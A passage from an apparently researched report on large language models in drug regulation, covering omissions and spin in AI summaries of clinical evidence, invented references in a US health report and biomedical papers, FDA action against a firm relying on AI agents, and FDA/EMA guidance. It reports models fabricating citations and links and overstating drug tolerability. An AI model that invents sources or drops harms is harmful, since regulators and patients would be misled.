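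In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, blinded reviewers repeatedly criticized the AI summaries for missing safety information. One model, Llama, wrote that a drug combination for bone marrow cancer had "similar efficacy but improved tolerability", although the trial had not shown that patients tolerated it better.

In a 2023 Pfizer project described in *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports*, six technology companies competed to summarize safety tables from Pfizer's own trials, with 22 reports held back for the final test. They could use no model stronger than GPT-3.5. The summaries varied widely in how many of a study's particular safety issues they mentioned. The Pfizer team concluded that ranking facts by importance, the step at which the two liver cases in the invented trial are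 lost, could not yet be automated and needed experts.

### Omission and spin by human authors

People also leave out a good deal when they write, so their notes are a fair comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per clinician-written note. In their own study, the prompt that led to the fewest omissions still left about two per note, all minor, although the two studies may have counted omissions differently.

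In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention. They then looked at 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of them lacked the item missing from the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items mattered little. That is reasonable, but doctors and models could also both be leaving out items that matter.

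Human authors did better than models in some comparisons. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than AI notes for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more sweeping than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's.

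Those experts had no product to sell. Press offices have more reason to exaggerate, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, and an applicant writing about its own drug has at least as much. Published research can omit harms even without a commercial motive. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer* found that 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about adverse events. Drug trials face much stricter rules, but the journal articles and reviews that models learn from include many that omit harms.

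### From clinic notes to dossiers

Hardly any of these experiments used a real dossier, so their error rates do not apply directly to regulatory submissions. The consultations in the GPT-4 test averaged 110 sentences, a tiny fraction of the length of the study reports behind a drug application. A longer source gives a model more to overlook, which is consistent with the low completeness of AutoIND's toxicology summaries. But applicants can use newer models, build prompts for one type of study and have specialists edit the result, which could reduce errors.

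Another difference is that clinicians in these tests judged how serious an omission was by whether it could change one patient's care, while a regulator has to compare groups of patients, often across several studies. Each Hy's law case in the invented trial is one person with abnormal blood tests. The cases become an adverse signal only when someone counts them together and sees that the control group has none. If one case occurred in each of two trials, an accurate summary of each trial could treat its case as an isolated result. None of these experiments tested whether summaries preserve a signal scattered in this way.

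An omission matters more when a reviewer uses the summary to decide which reports to open than when the reviewer reads the underlying report anyway, as FDA toxicologists usually do. The experiments measured errors in drafts, not whether people notice them.

### Ways to recover missing findings

One remedy is to give the model a fixed list of what the summary must contain. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in set fields for each of a patient's problems. The first version of the prompt produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes. They then added fixed headings and rules, such as keeping quantities and including every important negative finding. Major omissions fell to zero, and minor ones fell from 130 to 54. They compared the prompts on the same transcripts, so the final one may suit those consultations better than new ones.

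Plausible changes can also make notes worse. In another version, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This version produced 47 major omissions and 25 major unsupported statements, compared with 24 and 4 for a structured prompt.

Researchers have written similar lists for trials. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) uses 15 fixed questions, which cover serious adverse events separately from the most frequent minor ones. The template in *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) also separates these and records any frequency threshold the trial applied. Either would help with the invented trial if its doctors had recorded the liver cases as serious adverse events. But a patient who meets the Hy's law criteria may feel well, and the case may then appear only in the laboratory tables, so a checklist for drug dossiers would need an item that names Hy's law.

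It should also require an answer when there is nothing to report. *ClinicalTrialsHub* tells the model to omit fields that the source has no data for, so a missing field could mean that no such event occurred or that the model overlooked it. If the model instead had to write "none reported", like the "not mentioned" in the prompts for consultation notes, a person could check that claim.

Links from each claim to its source are better suited to catching inventions and distortions. Zyskind checked the cited papers separately and used the results to build answers in a fixed format, which raised from 8% to 95% the share of Astra's answers that plainly described a question as unstudied. But the links also need checking, because in *FDARxBench* the passages that models cited matched the expected ones only moderately. The best score was 0.53 out of 1 on single-section questions, although some of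 the other passages may have supported the answer equally well.

Neither links of this kind nor the automatic score that Williams used can reveal an omission. The score estimates whether the trial record supports each sentence of a summary, so a summary that left out every harm could still get a perfect score.

To find omissions, someone has to check whether each important finding in the source appears in the summary. Lin and colleagues automated this for hospital records. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences of a record doctors would include in their own summaries. For a new patient, the software picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and an LLM checks whether the AI summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. It found 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which an LLM judged importance.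 *CARE* (2026) describes another system that points out possible omissions, and in a preliminary study it helped reviewers cover more of them without taking longer.

The method that Lin and colleagues used is weak for rare harms because it learns from what people usually include. If past dossier summaries tended to omit isolated liver cases, a detector trained on them would probably rank such cases low.

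A separate search for rare serious events avoids this, at least for harms that someone can define in advance. A short program can find possible Hy's law cases without an LLM by comparing each patient's enzyme and bilirubin values with the limits. It can list every match, however rare, so that a doctor can check for other causes. LLMs are more useful where the evidence is in free text, such as a doctor's account of a case. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) found 83 studies of LLMs used for work such as detecting and extracting adverse drug reactions.

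Accuracy also depends on where the model searches. Rayeed and colleagues raised accuracy on safety questions by 15.8 percentage points by sending the questions to FDA labels, in cases where the label stated the answer. None of these experiments tested a dedicated search for rare harms on a full drug dossier. Such a search would also return many deaths and serious events unrelated to the drug, and an expert would still have to decide which belong in the summary.

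## Invented references in a US health report and in biomedical papers

Invented references got into a US government health report in 2025 and into nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed biomedical papers over about three years, even though they should be far easier to catch than omissions.

### The Make America Healthy Again report

On May 22, 2025, the Make America Healthy Again commission published a 73-page report on the causes of chronic illness in American children. The commission included Cabinet officials and senior government scientists, and was led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the head of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA. The report was a policy document that no regulator had to approve, but it used references much as a dossier does, to support claims about what drugs and chemicals do to people.

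A week later, two reporters checked the footnotes by searching for the titles, opening the journal issues and writing to the listed authors. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The report credited a paper on adolescent anxiety to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had studied adolescent mental health but had not written that paper. The lung specialist Harold Farber had not written "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma", which the report cited for its claim that 25 to 40% of mild cases are overprescribed. The report also cited two missing papers in a passage about drug advertising.

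These references looked plausible because they combined real researchers, roughly the right subjects and reputable journals. A reader who knew the field might well have recognized the names and not checked whether the papers existed.

NOTUS also found that the report misrepresented real papers. The report cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. It also applied a sleep study of college students to children. Sources differ on how many errors of each kind there were. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) counts four nonexistent papers and three misdescribed ones. NOTUS described that many of each in detail, so Tuquero may have left out the other nonexistent papers.

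The best evidence that someone used AI is the text "oaicite" in some of the web addresses, a marker that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. A Washington Post review, carried in the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, also found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once and at least 21 links were dead. People produce duplicates and dead links without AI, but the marker is hard to explain unless text came from an OpenAI product. The marker doesn't prove that the product invented the missing papers; one was attached to a New York Times product guide about baby formula. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred a question about AI to HHS, which did not reply to Tuquero.

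### What the government corrected

Leavitt attributed the problems to "formatting issues", and HHS said it had corrected minor errors that did not affect the report's substance. In a follow-up article, NOTUS counted at least 18 references that officials had edited or replaced, including all seven missing ones.

In several places the officials kept the claim, sometimes in weaker words, and found another source for it. One claim, that 20 to 25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety, had cited an invented source. Tuquero found that the new source, a report by the health policy organization KFF, gave 21%, so the original number was about right.

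Other new references, like some of the old ones, did not adequately support the claims they were cited for. For the claim about therapy and drugs, officials substituted an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that it covered only adults. For asthma, they dropped the 25 to 40% figure and cited a real study by Farber of one insurance program in Texas. Farber had already warned NOTUS against generalizing from it to the whole country. A footnote on school recess now had the correct authors and journal, but the study compared the behaviour of children with and without recess, so it could not show that recess had declined since the 1970s.

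Replacing the invented references did not ensure that the new sources supported the text. Officials also stopped marking their changes and deleted earlier correction notes, so later readers could not tell from the document which claims had lost their original source.

In 2026, a federal judge found that HHS had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that the citations appeared in grant solicitations, which invite organizations to apply for funding. Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026) names the judge as Christopher Cooper but says the citations appeared in a legal filing.

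### The Lancet audit of 2.5 million papers

The first large count of invented references in the biomedical literature appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University took 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked only the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main database of biomedical papers.

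For each reference, software retrieved the record behind the identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that when the two did not match, filters first removed likely false alarms, such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the claimed paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the paper turned up under another identifier, the team called the mismatch a reference error. If it turned up nowhere, they classed the reference as fabricated.

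Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, an average of about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026 (January to mid-February). For 2025 it was one in 458. The often-quoted "12-fold" increase refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

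Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 that the team checked. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

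The true number could be higher or lower. The software's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references was a false alarm. If that applies to the final count, some 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues themselves call the audit's finds "suspected fabrications" in a later paper, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). Some details may also have changed, because *The Lancet* has published an erratum to the letter (listed in the references of *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking software).

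But the team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed, and it skipped the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. The audit would therefore have missed an invented title and journal cited without an identifier. This omission probably matters more than the false alarms. *Nature* had reported a month earlier that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). "Invalid" may be broader than "fabricated", so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

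The audit could not determine who or what invented the references. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached the archive. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have contributed. In one surgical journal, two people were core co-authors of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated fashionable topics.

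LLMs tend to write plausible text without checking it, so they are a likely cause of much of the increase. Still, most papers written with AI seem to avoid the problem. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, far more than the share in which the audit found a fabricated reference.

### How an invented reference could reach a regulator

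Invented references could reach a regulator directly in a dossier that relies on published literature. An applicant may, for instance, cite papers to support the safety of an old ingredient instead of repeating others' studies. If an LLM drafts that section from memory, it may invent some of the papers. The Common Technical Document offers some protection, because Modules 4 and 5 have sections for copies of cited literature. An employee who has to obtain each paper will discover any that don't exist, but an invented paper could go unnoticed if the company leaves out the copy and the reviewer doesn't ask for it.

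An invented reference is harder to catch when it influences a dossier indirectly, through a real article that cites it. In the earlier example of the three rats with dying liver cells, suppose the applicant finds a peer-reviewed article which states that this strain of rat often develops such damage untreated. The study it cites for this doesn't exist. The applicant cites the article in good faith and puts the NOAEL at 30 instead of 10. Checking the dossier's reference list won't reveal the problem, because the article is real. The reviewer would have to look up the article's own references or compare the claim with the laboratory's records of untreated rats.

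Columbia Nursing reports that some of the fabricated references found in the audit already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. The higher fabrication rate in review articles also matters for dossiers, because reviews are convenient sources for applicants who need to summarize a large literature.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an invented reference in a drug dossier, a petition to the FDA or a public comment to a regulator. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since most of a dossier is confidential and a company that corrected such a reference would have no reason to announce it. The closest account comes from environmental policy. *Phantom science* (Parsons, 2026), a blog post by a marine scientist, describes several nonexistent references in a government report behind a major project. Most of the links worked but led to unrelated papers.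 Parsons suspected that AI had written the whole report, but does not name the report, so nobody else can check the account. The risk also exists within the FDA, where employees have said that the agency's generative AI, Elsa, invented studies, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

Petitions and comments could be more likely than dossiers to contain invented references, because anyone can write one and use an LLM to add references with almost no effort. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use AI to sort comments by topic and summarize them, while people draft the responses. A summary could repeat a commenter's claim without showing that the study cited for it doesn't exist. EPA says it bases its responses on the comments themselves and that staff supervise the process, but its public description doesn't mention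 checking references. Outsiders can check them, because the agency posts nearly all comments online.

### What a reference check can catch

The simplest check is to follow the link or identifier. This catches dead links like those in the commission's report, but it would miss the references Parsons found, whose links opened real papers on other subjects. A better program works as the audit did, comparing the title behind the identifier with the title in the reference, then searching several databases if they differ.

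Looking up a reference does not show whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. The replacement footnote on school recess would pass every bibliographic test. To find this kind of error, a person or a second model has to compare the claim with the paper's content, including whether the participants were adults or children.

Models make both kinds of error, and the rates depend heavily on whether they write from memory. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search on 69 passages from biomedical papers. They removed one reference from each passage and asked the models to supply it in full. The researchers could not find the paper named in 55.4% of the responses. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every bibliographic detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because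 it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary writing. Fifty of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some of those may have no real paper that fits. Models also differed widely in other tests. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 11.4% to 56.8% of references were invented, depending on the model, and *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% to 95% were invalid.

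Giving the model real papers to work from usually helps a great deal. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had 11 models choose their references from a supplied list. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave models search tools for biomedical databases and audited 4,863 citations from three open-weight models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked whether web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems had ever existed. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write reports from web searches and used an AI judge to compare the claims with their sources.

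| Test | Invented references or dead links | Real sources that did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues: from memory, 2026 models | 35.3% | not tested |
| *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*: supplied list | at most 1.2% | not tested |
| Jeong: biomedical search tools | 0.7% | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the AI judge |
| Rao and colleagues: web search | 3 to 13% | not tested |
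| Onweller and colleagues: web search, frontier models | 0 to 6% | 23 to 61% |

By Jeong's figures, a document with 100 references would contain about one that doesn't lead to any source, which a lookup would catch, and 10 to 16 that point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. In one example from the study, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a Covid vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. Software that compares titles could catch this error if the reference included the vaccine trial's title, but not if it gave only an identifier.

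Onweller and colleagues' higher rates probably overstate how many claims were false. Their judge failed any fact it was uncertain about, and their software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The questions were also general rather than medical. Their comparison of search depths is more informative, because the scoring stayed the same. As the limit on tool use rose from 2 calls to 150, the links kept working, but the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A longer search can therefore produce a more impressive reference list that supports a smaller share of the claims.

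A model with access to search may not use what it finds. In *GhostCite*, online search had no consistent effect on invalid references. Rao and colleagues found no archived copy of any dead link from four OpenAI systems, which suggests that the systems made up the addresses instead of retrieving them. Medicine had one of the highest rates of dead links, at 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test their own links, the rate of dead links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify 10 to 20% of addresses.

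The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better on both counts. People also make mistakes with references. Reviews cited in the Lancet letter found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. Software can already do most of the work of checking dossiers for references to papers that don't exist. Its judgements about whether a real paper supports a claim are still less certain, because Jeong's two AI judges gave different error rates and Jeong had not yet compared either with medical experts. If a dose or a warning depends on the claim, a qualified person has to check the paper itself.

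## The FDA's warning to a manufacturer that relied on AI, and the rules for applicants

On April 2, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its factory documents. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. In a warning letter, the FDA notifies a company of violations and lets it respond before considering steps such as seizing products. The FDA's reasoning about who must check AI-written text also matters to applicants, although Purolea's documents were not part of a dossier.

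### What the FDA found at Purolea

Investigators inspected the factory in late October 2025. According to FDA's published letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), they saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed the production area to the outdoors. The company released finished products without testing them for microbes and accepted its suppliers' test certificates without checking that the tests were reliable. Two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, had no FDA approval.

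The FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if the manufacturer had not used AI. The agency had scrutinized homeopathic drugs for more than a decade, as NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) points out. Three paragraphs of the long letter are about AI. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the action did not mean the agency was against AI.

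Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records. Specifications set the limits a product must meet, for example for strength and purity. Procedures are instructions for staff on how to do their work, and master production records contain the recipe and instructions for every batch. The investigators pointed out that the company had distributed its products without first doing process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The company replied that it had not known the law required this because its AI agent had never told it.

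The FDA blacked out what appear to be details of the agent and did not publish the company's prompts, so it is unclear whether anyone at Purolea asked the agent what the law required or only asked it to write documents. A model could write a good specification for an ointment without mentioning process validation.

The FDA also did not identify a mistake in any of the AI-written documents. It objected that the company had not reviewed them.

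### The two manufacturing rules

The FDA based its objection on 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the US rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It requires a company's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule dates from 1978 and applies regardless of who or what wrote the document. The FDA told Purolea that a company using AI to create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with GMP, and that failing to do so violates 211.22(c).

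The missing process validation fell under 21 CFR 211.100, which requires written procedures for production and process control to ensure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity the company claims. The quality unit must approve these procedures. The rule does not mention "process validation" by name, but the FDA has long interpreted it as requiring validation. Someone could read 211.100 carefully and still miss this duty, which is one reason drug makers employ people who know how the agency applies its rules. The FDA described Purolea's dependence on the agent as overreliance, meaning that the company accepted the agent's output without checking it adequately.

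Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The FDA also told the company to list its discontinued drugs and explain how it would verify the products still on the market. It advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation before trying to settle its compliance status with the agency. Purolea had 15 working days to reply.

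These manufacturing rules do not govern how an applicant summarizes a rat study. They overlap most with Module 3 of the dossier, which describes the applicant's specifications and manufacturing process. But the company is also responsible for the rest of the dossier. The signatory of Form FDA 356h, which accompanies a US marketing application, certifies that someone has reviewed the data and information and that, to the best of the signatory's knowledge, they are true and accurate. If a drafting tool leaves out the dose-formulation analysis, as AutoIND did, the applicant can hardly blame the tool or its vendor. The FDA took the same view of outside contractors in the Purolea letter, since it regards them as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its drugs whatever the contract says.

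### The FDA's seven steps for AI that produces evidence

The FDA's main advice to applicants on AI that produces evidence is in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The advice is not binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA wants evidence that a model is credible, meaning there are good grounds to trust its performance on a particular task.

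The applicant first states the question the model will help answer. In the FDA's example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials observed every participant in a clinic for 24 hours after dosing. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, and the question is which participants are low-risk.

In the second step, the applicant defines the context of use, which includes what the model does and what other evidence will inform the decision. Here, the model's output alone would determine who goes home.

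The third step is to assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high in this example. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. The FDA contrasts this with a model that uses images of vials to check how full they are. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are serious. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

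The applicant then plans how to test the model (step four), carries out the plan (five), reports the results and any departures from the plan (six), and decides whether the model is good enough for the job (seven). The plan should describe the model, the data used to develop it and the separate data used to test it. The FDA expects stricter criteria and more detail for riskier models. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together. If the model isn't good enough, the applicant can, for example, add other evidence to rely less on the model, or stop using it for that purpose.

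This framework would suit AI drafting quite well. Suppose a model writes the toxicology summary for the rat study with the dying liver cells. A wrong NOAEL could lead to an unsafe dose, so the consequences are serious. The model's influence is low if a toxicologist checks the summary against the study report, much as staff measure the sampled vials. It is much higher if an editor reads only the draft.

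### Whether the draft guidance covers AI-written submissions

The FDA's scope clause excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only when the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of results from a study.

On one reading, the FDA regards drafting as office work and excludes it from the guidance entirely. The agency probably intended this, because Fakhouri, the former FDA official who reads it this way, was the drug center's named contact for the draft guidance. On a stricter reading, the guidance excludes drafting only if it meets the condition. A false NOAEL in a summary would not change the study's results, but it could affect patient safety if people relied on it to set a dose.

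The guidance covers a model that reads doctors' notes and classifies each patient's adverse events, because that model produces data, but not one that only drafts sentences from a finished table. A model that chooses which of 40 findings the summary will mention is harder to place, since that choice can determine what a reviewer learns about the drug. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early, but a company that thinks of its tool as a writing aid might not realize that the guidance could apply.

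The FDA appears not to have finalized or replaced the guidance. In mid-2026 the FDA still called it a draft on its page about AI in drug development, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". A final version might have a different title, because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as FDA (2026) explains on a page published in November.

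The guidance the FDA has planned since then mainly covers other uses of AI. The drug center's February 2026 agenda included AI in drug manufacturing, according to *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* (Eglovitch, 2026). In July the center added a document on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). The center does not have to keep to its agenda. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have also made the timing less certain. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority.

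### The joint American and European principles

In January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten shared principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They apply to AI that generates or analyzes evidence at any stage from laboratory studies to monitoring after launch. Like the FDA's draft guidance, they therefore do not clearly cover a model that only writes about evidence. (EMA has separate principles for its own staff's use of LLMs.)

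Under the first five principles, each AI system should be human-centric, be checked in proportion to its risk, meet existing legal and technical standards, have a defined context of use, and involve experts in both AI and its field of use throughout. The other five cover traceable data and decisions, sound design, testing suited to the risk, monitoring over time, and plain information for users and patients about how a system works and its limitations.

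Each principle is at most a few sentences long, and the document sets no error rates or required tests. The law firm McGuireWoods describes it as "not formal industry guidance" in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*. A company could agree with all ten principles and still not know whether it may file a summary that a model drafted.

Two of them would still be useful for drafting. One is to document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. For a summary, that could mean a record linking each statement to a page of a study report. The other is to test the complete system, including how people interact with the AI.

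### The EU's draft manufacturing annex

European regulators were stricter about generative AI in factories. In July 2025 they published *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's GMP rules written with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The draft allows AI in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model stays fixed during use and always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI, including LLMs, for critical applications. They may use it for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

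The draft annex might have prohibited what Purolea did even if someone had reviewed the documents. A master production record determines how workers make a drug, so an inspector could well call writing one a critical application. A company could reply that the model affects the product only indirectly, because a person approves the record first. The draft does not resolve this. The FDA is more permissive in its letter to Purolea, which allows AI to help with procedures and specifications as long as the quality unit clears the output.

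Requiring identical outputs has some value because a company cannot easily test a system whose answers vary, but a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

The draft also requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This requirement is sensible, but any company would find it hard to meet for drafting documents. Drapeau (2026), in the opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human process. Drapeau argues that companies should also test the reviewers, for example by seeing whether they notice an altered fact or an invented reference under time pressure.

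Regulators may soften the exclusion. Many respondents to the consultation wanted risk-based rules rather than a categorical ban on LLMs, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. On June 30 and July 1, 2026, EMA held a workshop on possible safeguards, and it was reassessing its position, GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported. The text was still a draft on August 11, and EMA's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final version in the last quarter of the year, according to Drapeau. The annex covers the manufacture of medicines and active substances, so a company that has to keep an LLM out of a critical manufacturing decision could still use the same model to draft the safety summaries in its dossier.

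### Whether applicants must disclose AI drafting

None of these documents requires applicants to disclose that an AI drafted part of a dossier, and there seems to be no such rule elsewhere in American or EU drug law. EMA (2026) published notes from a meeting on February 4, 2026, at which industry associations asked which uses of generative AI in submissions are acceptable and how open applicants should be about AI-generated content. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on these points, that very detailed rules might not be feasible, and that applicants are ultimately responsible for compliance.

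If an applicant uses a model to decide which trial participants need monitoring, the FDA's draft guidance recommends documenting the model and discussing with the agency whether to submit that documentation or keep it available for inspection. But the FDA will probably never learn that an applicant used a model to write the summary of what happened to those participants.

One reason to require applicants to disclose their use of AI is that reviewers could then look for the errors a particular tool tends to make. A reviewer who knew that AutoIND had drafted a summary, and knew the tool's record, would have had good reason to look first for the dose-formulation analysis. A statement that the applicant "used AI" would help much less, because tools differ and so do the checks people make afterwards.

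Disclosure would also help when someone later discovers a fault in a drafting tool. If one version turned out to omit results from control animals, an agency could find every dossier written with it. At present it would have to ask each company. Agencies could also compare how many corrections AI-drafted and human-drafted sections need, which nobody has yet done for real dossiers.

One objection to requiring disclosure of AI use is that it would not change who is responsible. The applicant must submit accurate text whether an employee, a consultant or a model wrote it, and agencies do not usually ask which consultant wrote which paragraph. The requirement would also need a threshold. Correcting grammar with an LLM is very different from generating a first draft, but much writing falls between the two, and an expert may rewrite a draft until little of the model's wording remains. If most applicants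 use AI somewhere, nearly every dossier will carry the same label and reviewers will learn to ignore it.

A label disclosing AI use could also mislead reviewers, who might distrust a well-checked AI draft and read an unlabeled one less carefully. Honest applicants would then attract more scrutiny than those who hid their use of AI, and an agency would struggle to prove the concealment. At the February meeting, the regulators also warned against administrative burdens that could hinder responsible innovation.

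These objections are strong against a simple label on the front of the dossier but weaker against a duty to keep records. The applicant would record which tool and version drafted each section, who checked it, and against which study reports. It could hold these records for inspection, as the FDA already proposes for some credibility reports. The records would make faults traceable and show whether anyone had done the checking that Purolea had not. They would not warn a reviewer reading the summary unless the agency asked for them during the review.

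EMA may have to address the question within a few years. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require it to develop guidance on AI in several areas, including the procedures for authorizing medicines, and EMA has said it will start before the law is adopted.

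## The FDA's first AI assistant for reviewers in 2025

The FDA began giving an LLM to its own reviewers nearly a year before it warned Purolea. Marty Makary, a cancer surgeon who became commissioner in spring 2025, thought the agency had held enough conferences about AI and should start using it. On May 8 he announced that a pilot with scientific reviewers was complete and gave every FDA center until June 30 to adopt the technology. The FDA launched the tool, Elsa, across the agency on June 2, four weeks before the deadline.

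The FDA has disclosed little about the pilot. The announcement by FDA (2025) doesn't give the number of reviewers, the tasks they tried or how often the model was wrong. The only evidence it offers is praise from two officials. Makary said he was "blown away", and Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug center, said the technology had let him do in minutes "scientific review tasks" that used to take three days. Some employees told the news site STAT that the agency had so far piloted the tool only for summarizing texts, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025).

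The agency had a strong reason to want faster work because the government had announced plans in March to lay off 3,500 FDA employees (McKay, 2025, *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*).

### What Elsa was meant to do

Elsa ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose training data ended in April 2024. Elsa had no internet connection. Employees could ask it questions, including about documents they uploaded. In its launch announcement, the FDA said the models did not train on data from the companies it regulates.

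In its announcement, the FDA said Elsa would summarize adverse events for safety assessments, compare product labels, and write code for databases of nonclinical data. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for how a trial will run) and to identify factories and other sites that inspectors should visit first.

Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others. An employee who compares two labels has both texts at hand. A summary of thousands of adverse events is much harder to check, and it could omit the two liver cases in the invented trial as easily as an applicant's summary could. If Elsa left a badly run factory off a list of inspection targets, inspectors might have no other reason to go there.

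### The six-minute claim

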